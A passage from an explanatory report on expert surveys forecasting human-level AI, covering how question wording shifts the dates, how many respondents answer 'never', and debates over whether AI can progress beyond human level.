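### Every task or every occupation

The difference between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is even larger. The 2023 forecast reaches a 50% chance in 2047 for HLMI (tasks) but not until 2116 for FAOL (occupations). The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. Each respondent answered only one of the two questions, so none had to reconcile the two dates.

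Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Respondents may have understood HLMI and FAOL as the same event and reacted to the wording. If so, replacing "task" with "occupation" would have moved the forecast by 69 years, and neither date would be very reliable.

Perhaps respondents do think of them as different events. A nurse's job includes noticing which patient needs attention first and taking responsibility when something goes wrong, and people may not think of these as tasks. Both forecasts could then be sincere, but the HLMI date of 2047 would be for something less than a full replacement for human workers, and would be too early for slightly superhuman AI.

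FAOL respondents may have allowed for wars and other disasters, since only the HLMI question ruled out major disruption to science, but this probably explains little of the gap. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the published forecasts, the probability of FAOL reaches 20% in 2051, when the probability of HLMI is already above 50%. If disruption were the only difference, respondents would have to believe there is at least a 60% chance that a disaster prevents full automation by mid-century.

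Finally, FAOL respondents answered some warm-up questions. They first gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated and said when that would happen. Jobs in computing and mathematics were the most common choice, with 91 answers, followed by jobs in science, with 77. These respondents had therefore just thought about a very hard case when they reached FAOL. This may have reminded them of difficulties that the HLMI respondents overlooked, which would make 2047 too early, or led them to focus on a single job, which would make 2116 too late.

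A future survey could test some of these explanations by asking one group about FAOL without the warm-up questions and another with the assumption of no disruption added, then measuring how much the gap shrinks.

Grace and colleagues also tried a method that does not ask for dates. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL, but it only weakly supports the earlier date, because an area such as speech recognition could reach human level long before machines can do every task. The 19 years may be too long for the areas themselves, since 60% of respondents thought progress in their area had been faster in the second half of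 their time there.

### The LEAP question about rapid progress

Even a clear answer can mislead if surveyors report it as the answer to a different question. The Forecasting Research Institute published the first LEAP results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (November 2025). Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outdoes every human software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks, and finds new cures for cancer without human help.

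The institute then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Two readers objected online that a share of votes is not a probability. Let p be the chance that a panelist gives to rapid progress. Let a be the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b the share that would choose it anyway if it didn't. The share that the panelist should expect is

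s = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

Suppose a panelist thinks that rapid progress has a 25% chance of happening, that 90% of the panel would recognize it if it did, and that 10% would see it even if it didn't. The expected share of the panel that sees rapid progress is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%. But the single most likely share is 10%, because rapid progress probably won't happen. The same belief leads to an answer of 25%, 30% or 10%, depending on how the panelist reads the question. The institute scores answers by their squared error, which makes 30% the best answer, but few people would work that out during a long survey. One of the forecasters later said they had misread the question.

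For someone who read the question correctly, p = (s − b)/(a − b). If the panelist views the panel as in the example, an answer of 23% means a 16% chance of rapid progress. If the panelist expects 70% of the panel to recognize rapid progress when it happens and 5% to see it when it doesn't, the same answer means a 28% chance. The published number could therefore be too high or too low, and nobody can correct it without knowing what each panelist thought of the others.

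The institute had a good reason for asking about the panel. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether "rapid progress" happened, so nobody can score a forecast of it objectively, but anyone can count the panel's votes. One author also pointed out that this was a single question in a long report whose main findings had other support.

Another complaint was that panelists had to choose one of the three scenarios even if they expected less progress than the slow one described. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots could make coffee in some homes. The author replied that "best match" covers panelists who expected less, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

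By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the report to give the 23% as the expected share of panelists. But the original version had already spread. In a blog post that month, the former IBM executive Wladawsky-Berger (2025) wrote that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance" of rapid progress.

In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel for timelines for AGI and for a rapid scenario. The AGI question, about whether *most* of the panel will agree that AGI exists, is better because a majority either agrees by a given date or doesn't, so the answer is a real probability. But answering it still requires forecasting both AI and the panelists, who might be slow to agree that an existing system is AGI.

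### Example odds and the risk of extinction

The largest wording effect that Grace and colleagues mention comes from an experiment about the risk that AI poses to human survival, not timelines. In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates to estimate that risk. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others first read the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". Their median answer was about 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of about 750,000.

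The experiment changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so either may have caused the difference. It also doesn't show which answer was better. Someone who writes 5% may just mean "unlikely", without having compared the risk with others. But the examples may have led people to give tiny numbers, since someone who has just read about lightning might assume that extinction should be rarer still.

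Grace doubts that AI researchers would react as strongly. A researcher who meant one in a million would be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%. ESPAI respondents who had thought more about the effects of smarter-than-human machines had probably seen more examples of unlikely events, yet they gave similar or higher estimates of the risk. As far as Grace knows, nobody else has observed such a large effect.

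These replies are reasonable, and the result matters less for timelines than for extinction, because people have more trouble telling one in a thousand from one in a million than telling 30% from 50%, and the best-known timeline figures are 50% dates. For HLMI, naming years instead of probabilities changed the estimated wait by a factor of two. That is far smaller than a factor of 750,000, but still enough to change what a government or a student choosing a career should plan for.

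### What to do with a headline year

Newspapers usually report a single date. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, for example, puts the HLMI forecast in its headline and rounds it to 20 years. Adamczewski found that reports of the survey mention HLMI far more often than FAOL, although Grace and colleagues gave the two equal prominence. The same survey supports all of these years:

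| Event and method | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|
| HLMI, respondents name years | 2040 |
| HLMI, both kinds of answer together | 2047 |
| HLMI, respondents name probabilities | 2057 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, median curve (Adamczewski) | 2073 |
| FAOL, both kinds of answer together | 2116 |

A larger survey would not have narrowed this range. Averaging many guesses cancels errors in different directions, but not the effect of a question that pushes most people the same way. AI Impacts lists the inconsistency among the survey's main weaknesses and says readers should treat the forecasts as "rough estimates".

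A reader who sees a headline year should check which event it refers to and look for at least two points on the curve. Adamczewski suggests reporting that full automation has a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This combines HLMI and FAOL, which makes sense only if they are the same event, but it at least shows how uncertain the forecast is. It also helps to know how much the experts disagree. A quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more.

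Comparisons between surveys with the same wording are more reliable than the date from any one survey, because any bias from the wording should affect both surveys in a similar way. The HLMI date moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, which is evidence that researchers' expectations changed, even if neither date is right.

The low probabilities are more informative than the 50% year about whether such AI is too hard to build. Of the respondents who gave probabilities for HLMI, at least 15% gave it a 10% chance or less of arriving within 40 years. For FAOL, at least half gave a 10% chance or less within 50 years. Skepticism about machines that can do every job was therefore common among AI researchers in 2023, although the survey doesn't show how many skeptics thought such machines were impossible and how many only expected a long wait.

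## When do surveyed researchers expect human-level AI?

In most surveys since 2009, respondents have given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2075. Among authors at the main machine-learning conferences, that date stayed close to 2060 in surveys from 2016 to 2022, then fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The newest answers, from LEAP's experts in April and May 2026, imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Few respondents since 2011 have said that human-level AI will never come, although many more have said so about superintelligence.

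### The dates since 1972

The surveys differ in their respondents and questions. For *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom polled people at a January 2011 conference held by their Oxford research center, the Future of Humanity Institute. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Walsh asked specialists in AI and robotics a question from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a late-2019 survey of researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences. The table shows the forecast dates from these and the other main surveys, many of them as listed by AI Impacts. A dash means there is no comparable date.

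| Survey | Sample | Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Adult human intelligence | – | 2022 (single guess) | – |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 conference participants | Virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | Most professions, at a typical human's level | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
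| ESPAI, 2016 | 352 conference authors | HLMI | 2025 | 2061 | – |
| Walsh, 2017 | 200 AI experts | Most professions, at a typical human's level | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Walsh, 2017 | 101 robotics experts | The same | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 164 conference participants | One system able to do 99% of paid tasks | 2046 | 2074 | 2117 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 conference authors | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2039 | 2060 | 2119 |
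| ESPAI, 2022 | 461 conference authors | HLMI | 2029 | 2060 | 2288 |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 1,714 authors | HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | 2186 |
| LEAP, 2026 | Expert panel | LEAP's AGI | – | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | – |

The results above the last row are now out of date. Grace and colleagues published their ESPAI paper in October 2025, but its newest survey answers are from October 2023.

The 50% dates are easier to compare than the 10% and 90% dates, because Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's curves, which lets a few extreme answers shift the 10% and 90% dates. Zhang and colleagues instead built a single curve from the median shape and median timescale, which gives extreme answers less influence. This difference probably explains much of why the 90% date was 2119 in 2019 but 2288 in 2022, even though the 50% dates were the same. In Zhang and colleagues' data, switching between the two methods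 hardly changed the 50% date.

The term HLMI can also mislead, because Müller and Bostrom's definition sets a much lower bar than the ESPAI's. Even a review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), mistakenly uses Müller and Bostrom's definition when it reports the ESPAI's 69-year gap between forecasts for tasks and occupations.

### From Michie to Müller and Bostrom

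In 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to build a computing system with adult human intelligence. One person answered ten years, 17 answered twenty, 19 answered fifty and 25 answered more than fifty. Müller and Bostrom print these numbers as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably counts of people. The median answer was fifty years. AI Impacts points out that this result doesn't fit the common belief that early predictions about AI were shockingly optimistic.

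The predicted wait for human-level AI was 39 years in the 2011 poll and about 27 years in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Müller and Bostrom had remarked that AI predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when they are made. Their own result fits that pattern, but most of the others in the table don't.

Müller and Bostrom's headline year of 2040 strongly reflects the answers of one group, the 72 of 170 respondents who had attended conferences on AGI. Their median was 2040. The median was 2050 for both the Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited AI authors, of whom 29 replied. The fourth group came from a conference on the philosophy of AI at which Hubert Dreyfus had been a keynote speaker. Müller and Bostrom describe its members as often critical of large claims for easy progress, yet their median was 2048, slightly earlier than that of the most-cited authors.

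### A date that stood still

In 2016, researchers who had published at two AI conferences answered the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). They gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061. In 2022, researchers who had published at the same two conferences gave a 50% chance by 2060.

A forecast date should stay the same when events go roughly as expected, so a stable date does not mean that researchers ignored six years of progress. The expected wait had shrunk from 45 years to about 37. If researchers always placed human-level AI a generation away, as people sometimes joke, the date would have moved six years later.

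The surveys in between fit the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the 2016 answers with their own method and got 2058, against 2060 for their 2019 sample. They also resurveyed some 2016 respondents and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. This small group had moved from 2062 to 2076. The shift could easily be chance, but it shows that an average can stay steady even when people change their minds a lot.

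Walsh's AI experts also gave 2061, but for a machine that only had to do most professions as well as a typical human. The ESPAI's respondents had given the same year for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The surveys used different samples and methods, which limits the comparison, but if respondents read the definitions closely, one would expect the harder milestone to get a later date.

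Gruetzemacher and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same people about several levels of automation. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance of a single system able to do 90% of paid human tasks after about 33 years, in 2051. It reached a 50% chance for 99% of tasks after 56 years, more than two decades later. Someone can therefore expect AI to do nearly all human work soon and still give a very late date for all of it.

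### Thirteen years in one

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the HLMI date moved from 2060 to 2047. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that time. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a forecast review by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, takes the change as a sign that ChatGPT's success surprised researchers as much as everyone else.

This is probably most of the explanation, because the obvious alternatives don't explain the change well. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but researchers who published in the four new ones held similar opinions to the rest. Chance is also unlikely. Grace and colleagues calculated that, among respondents who named years, a difference this large would occur about once in 10,000 times if opinion had not changed. The wording can't explain it either. Even the respondents who named probabilities, and so gave later forecasts, reached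 50% after 34 years, sooner than the 37 years for everyone in 2022.

A change in what researchers felt comfortable saying is harder to rule out. Two widely signed open letters about AI safety also appeared in 2023, and they may have made an early date seem more respectable. The survey can't distinguish researchers who had learned something new from those who had become more willing to say what they already thought.

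The two surveys shared 32 questions about particular tasks. On average, those dates moved only one year earlier, and eleven of them moved later, which is puzzling if researchers had simply concluded that AI was progressing faster. The average change may have been small partly because respondents already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, which left less room for the dates to move earlier. But researchers also do not seem to work out a date for HLMI by combining their forecasts for separate tasks. Between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, too, the forecast date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved 25 years earlier, while the date for human-level AI hardly changed.

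The thirteen-year fall sounds less dramatic when put as a probability, though the change of opinion is still substantial. A straight line between the 2022 survey's 10% and 50% points gives about a 33% chance of HLMI by 2047, compared with 50% in the 2023 survey.

The date for FAOL changed much more erratically. It moved 28 years later, from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in the 2022 survey, and then 48 years earlier, to 2116 in the 2023 survey. The probability curve for FAOL rises so slowly that a change of a few percentage points can shift its 50% date by decades.

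### How far apart the respondents are

The medians are much closer together than the individual answers. In the 2011 poll, a quarter of those who gave a year for a 50% chance of human-level AI said 2040 or earlier, and a quarter said 2080 or later. The earliest answer was 2030 and the latest was 3050. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the medians of the four groups were within ten years of each other, but the individual answers had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 153 years. A few answers in the very distant future inflate that number, but the most-cited authors also disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 110 years.

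People who choose to forecast AI progress give much earlier dates than surveyed researchers. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in the project's 2025 forecasting exercise gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. 80,000 Hours reports that in February 2026 the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. That date had moved much closer since 2020, when it was about 50 years away, but it had moved two years later over the previous year. The Metaculus definition of AGI includes some robotics but doesn't require working independently for long periods, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most office jobs.

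The general public gave earlier dates than experts in one survey and later dates in another. Walsh also surveyed 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing AI, and their 50% date was 2039, more than two decades before the experts'. These readers had chosen to read about an AI victory, which may be why they were so optimistic. On one near-term question in LEAP, experts expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, while members of the public expected this by 2037.

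### What the LEAP panel expected in spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have proven records in forecasting tournaments, also said 80%, and their median year was 2047.

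Those years assume that AGI comes before 2100. Without that assumption, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. It reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5%, if the conditional chance rises in a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures. The overall chance never reaches 90% this century.

Even the 40% is approximate, because the median of one question times the median of another need not equal the median of the combined answers. Suppose there were only three panelists:

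| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if it comes before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| Second | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Third | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 28.5% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the middle panelist's overall chance is only 28.5%. Multiplying the medians does work if the panelists who are surest that AGI will come also expect it soonest. The pairs are then 95% with 90%, 80% with 50%, and 40% with 30%, and the middle overall chance is 40%. This arrangement seems more likely, since someone who sees few obstacles to AGI should both be confident that it will come and expect it soon. So 40% is a fair estimate, but it could be quite inaccurate.

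The institute also describes the bar for AGI inconsistently. The survey question required a system to beat the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote in the institute's post calls the bar "top human performance", which is much harder. Panelists presumably used the longer definition in the question. They also had to allow for the panel being slow to agree, so they may expect the technology itself a few years before the dates they gave.

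The difference between 2047 in the 2023 ESPAI and 2050 in LEAP doesn't show that experts became more cautious, because the surveys differ in several ways. LEAP asked only about non-physical work, which should make its date earlier, but it required agreement among the panelists, which should make it later. Its panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists. The ESPAI's curves also assume that HLMI arrives eventually, whereas LEAP's panelists could say that AGI would probably not come this century.

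LEAP asked one question twice, which gives a better guide to whether opinion moved. Panelists rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity and level 9 a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, but about three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. By May, neither group's views had changed as abruptly as opinion did in 2023.

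### Since May 2026

LEAP's next two waves covered other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the ninth, in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the tenth, which was about benefits such as longer lives. No newer ESPAI appears to have come out, and no survey seems to have asked researchers for dates since AI systems proved a series of famous mathematical results between September and December 2026. The LEAP forecast is therefore the best recent evidence of expert opinion, but it is seven months old.

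Evidence since then suggests that some informed people now expect AGI much sooner. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research if necessary. It says that the companies believe they could be close to automating that research. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, added that these companies are close to building AI that surpasses the best people by nearly every measure of intelligence, which roughly describes slightly superhuman AGI. For comparison, 80,000 Hours reports that the median respondent to the 2023 ESPAI gave only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033.

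In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. The views of experts who spoke up don't show what a typical researcher believes. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. But a researcher could favor that with almost any date in mind, so the result doesn't show when they expect human-level AI.

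The LEAP dates may also have been too late when the panel gave them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, and superforecasters even more so. If panelists learn from such errors, their next dates for AGI should be earlier, though an error over 18 months does not show how far off a forecast for 2050 is.

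### How many respondents say "never"

Researchers who predict a late date may only think that a lot of work is left. Answering "never" is closer to the view that human-level AI is too hard to build, so the share of researchers who give that answer is the most direct measure of support for that view. This share varies greatly depending on the question.

The highest figures come from questions about performance beyond human level. In 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the AAAI, mostly senior researchers, when we would achieve superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, 25% said "never" and 67.5% said in more than 25 years.

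| Survey | What would never happen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | 50 of 123 (41%) |
| AGI-09, 2009 | Superhuman AI | 9 of 21 (43%) |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | Human-level AI | 2 of 35 (6%) |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | A 10% chance of human-level AI | 2 of 170 (1%) |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | A 50% chance | 7 of 170 (4%) |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | A 90% chance | 28 of 170 (16%) |
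| Etzioni, 2016 | Superintelligence | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | One system able to do 90% of paid tasks | 8 of 164 (5%) |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | One system able to do 99% of paid tasks | 15 of 164 (9%) |
| ESPAI, 2023 | A 90% chance of HLMI | Under 0.5% |

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the 28 people who ticked "never" for a 90% chance of human-level AI thought that its probability would never reach 90%. They were not all saying that it is impossible, since someone who gives it an 80% chance of arriving eventually should also tick that box. Only two of the 170 ticked "never" for a 10% chance. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 9% includes anyone who gave a wait of more than 5,000 years for any of the three probabilities, so it is an upper limit on the share who rejected human-level AI outright.

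Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, which makes their 90% date too early. If the 142 people who didn't answer "never" all gave a year, the published median of 2075 lies between the 71st and 72nd earliest answers. Counting "never" as later than any year would move the median to between the 85th and 86th.

In their survey, 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" when asked which research methods might contribute most to human-level AI. This is strange, because only two people ticked "never" when asked by what year there would be a 10% chance of human-level AI. Perhaps some misread the option, or ticked it to show a general distrust of the question and then gave a date anyway.

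The AI@50 figure probably overstates how many people thought human-level AI impossible. The 41% who answered "never" were asked about simulating *every* aspect of intelligence. On the same day, participants said when we would understand the brain's mental steps well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought, and only 19 of 89 (21%) answered "never". For understanding the brain's architecture well enough, 15 of 110 (14%) did. Much of the 41% may therefore be due to the word "every".

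Grace and colleagues do not emphasize the share of ESPAI respondents who answered "never," but we can calculate an upper limit. Adamczewski counted each "never" as 100,000,000 years and found a mean wait of about 457,000 years for a 90% chance of HLMI. If every other answer had been zero, 0.46% of respondents (457,000/100,000,000) would have had to answer "never." The other answers were above zero, so the true share is slightly lower. It is far below the 16% that Müller and Bostrom found for the same probability. One likely reason is that their form had a "never" box, while ESPAI respondents had to think of that answer themselves. Many skeptics probably typed a large number of years instead.

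Very late dates were much more common than "never". In 1972, 25 of Michie's 62 counted respondents (40%) expected human-level AI to take more than fifty years. Walsh's AI experts gave a median date of 2109 for a 90% chance of human-level AI, so at least half of them chose a date after 2100 or answered "never". These respondents doubted that human-level AI was close, or were unwilling to be 90% sure of it this century, but most did not rule it out.

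Few respondents ruled out human-level AI in the surveys that asked about it directly from 2011 on. Between 1% and 6% did so in surveys that gave them a clear way to say it, compared with the 25% of AAAI Fellows and 43% of the AGI-09 group who ruled out something beyond human level. The samples are too different to treat the gap as a measurement, but within the AGI-09 group, too, fewer people ruled out human-level AI than something beyond it.

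## How hard is the step from human level to slightly above it?

Someone can accept that human-level AI is coming and still doubt that anything smarter will follow. At least three of the 21 respondents at AGI-09 seem to have thought something like this. People who expect progress to stall near the human level usually argue that machines learn from people and so can't surpass them, that intelligence depends on a culture as well as a brain, or that each improvement takes more resources than the last. None of these arguments gives much reason to expect progress to stop at the human level in particular, though the last is a serious objection to an intelligence explosion.

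### Can a machine trained on human work surpass it?

Language models start by learning to predict text that people wrote. A model that only imitates people might end up no better than they are, because it would copy their mistakes too.

But an AI that learns by imitating people can be more accurate than they are, because people make different mistakes. Suppose three doctors each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions about diagnoses correctly, and their errors are unrelated. A machine that learned to give the majority's answer would be right about 90% of the time. It would gain nothing, however, on questions where all three believed the same false theory.

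To correct errors that everyone shares, a machine needs a way to tell when a new answer is better than the usual human one. Games provide a way to do this. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned from a large collection of human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. Within three days it was far better than any person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the intelligence explosion since the 1990s, emphasizes this example in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute.) He adds that human civilization also taught itself, without a more advanced civilization to learn from.

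Unlike Go, most work has no clear winner. Mathematics comes close to Go in this respect, and in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that no person had managed to prove. So training on human work does not limit AI to human level in every field, but a machine may have trouble surpassing people where good answers are hard to recognize.

People also find it hard to improve without good feedback. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) cites a 1992 study that sorted professions by how well their experts perform. Weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters did well, while court judges, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts did badly. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and soon learns whether the forecast was right, while an intelligence analyst may never find out. In some fields with poor feedback, experienced people are hardly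 better than novices. It might be hard for a machine to improve in those fields, but it wouldn't have to improve much to beat the experts.

### Brains, bodies and culture

François Chollet, creator of the neural-network toolkit Keras, argued in the 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that intelligence depends on body and culture as well as the brain. Children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, never properly acquire language. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. Chollet doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days. He concluded that a superhuman brain in a human body today would probably achieve no more than a smart person does. If a better brain were enough, he argued, people with exceptionally high IQs would already be solving the great unsolved problems.

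Yudkowsky answers that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot. Go masters draw on a vast record of earlier games, but AlphaGo Zero learned without it. He also thinks we can learn little about what is possible from differences between people, because all human brains have nearly the same design. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster. Someone who had studied only chimpanzees could have argued in the same way that no primate would ever reach the Moon, since even the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

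Yudkowsky seems right that nobody can infer a limit on intelligence from the achievements of the cleverest people. But Chollet's point about the environment matters for some kinds of work. A machine that designs drugs has to wait for the results of clinical trials, however clever it is. This reduces its advantage over human chemists but doesn't remove it.

*Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes a related objection from the inventor Jeff Hawkins, that intelligent machines will need training in each field, which takes time. Its reply is that many copies could gain experience at once and share what they learned. A thousand copies working for one day would gain nearly three years of experience. This is hard to do for now, because standard language models don't turn what they learn on the job into lasting skills.

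Chollet also claimed that general intelligence does not exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies with an example about predicting coin tosses. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. A more general rule, due to Laplace, estimates the chance of heads after M heads and N tails as

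(M + 1)/(M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives about a 67% chance of heads on the next flip, and it will gradually learn the bias of any coin. A person is more general still, and can notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would only estimate that tails is more likely. All three would fail in a world without patterns, but our world has many. The theorem gives no reason to think that people are the most general learners possible in a world like ours.

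Chollet wrote that civilization may eventually produce "artificial brains with greater intelligence than that of a single human". But he denied that such a brain could then build a better one by itself, because no person could build an AI alone either. If he is right, civilization as a whole will build slightly superhuman AI and then gradually improve it.

### When each gain costs more than the last

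In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) makes the most detailed recent case against an intelligence explosion. The hypothesis is that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

One of Thorstad's reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies put far more people and money into it. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries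 are gone no matter who does the research.

Bottlenecks could also limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI makes nine-tenths of the work ten times faster and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole job goes only about five times faster. Even if the nine-tenths took no time, the job would go only ten times faster. Yudkowsky accepts that bottlenecks would slow progress somewhat. He guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster, since they would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

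Thorstad also points out that computing power has grown much faster than what computers can do with it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in playing strength.

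These are good reasons to doubt that AI will become thousands of times more intelligent within a few years, but much weaker reasons to expect it to stall at the human level. An 18-fold fall in productivity over 43 years means that the same amount of progress took about 7% more research each year. That adds up over decades, but it hardly matters for one more improvement. Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence, and that falling productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

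The same is true of linear gains. If every doubling of computing power adds the same number of points to a chess program's rating, then the first 100 points above the world champion's level take no more doublings than the previous 100 did. A modest lead can also matter a lot. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of a leading chess program in 2016. The rating formula implies that the program would score about 94% against Carlsen. If there were no draws and the program won each game with that probability, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

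Gwern uses this example against an argument from computational complexity, which holds that most intelligent work consists of problems that get harder so quickly as they grow that a better mind can solve only slightly larger ones. The rewards would also be only slightly greater, so smarter machines would change little. One reply is that many hard problems, such as the traveling salesman problem, are manageable in practice. Another is that small advantages accumulate. A trader who beats the market by one percentage point each year may become very rich, and a shipping company that plans its routes 1% better can underprice its rivals.

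Ramez Naam gave a numerical version of the argument. He says that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern objects that the AI could copy itself and get a machine 100% as intelligent.

Naam also seems to have applied the rule to the AI but not to the team. If the team has an intelligence of 1 and built a mind of 2, it solved a problem of difficulty 2² = 4. An AI with twice the team's ability should be able to solve a problem of difficulty 8, and so build a mind of √8, or about 2.8. The next machine would reach about 3.4 and the one after it 3.7, with later ones approaching 4. Naam is therefore right that this rule produces no runaway growth, but the machines still end up nearly four times as intelligent as the team.

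### One step and many steps

A simple calculation separates the first step beyond human level from the explosion that might follow. Suppose that the first step takes a time T. Each step makes the builders r times faster, but each new step takes k times as much work as the last. The second step then takes T × (k/r), the third takes T × (k/r)², and so on. If k is smaller than r, the steps get shorter, and the total time never exceeds

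T/(1 − k/r).

With k = 1.2 and r = 1.5, that limit is 5T. If the two values are swapped, each step takes 25% longer than the last, and the total grows without limit. The table shows both cases for a first step of two years.

| Step | Years for this step (k = 1.2, r = 1.5) | Total years | Years for this step (k = 1.5, r = 1.2) | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
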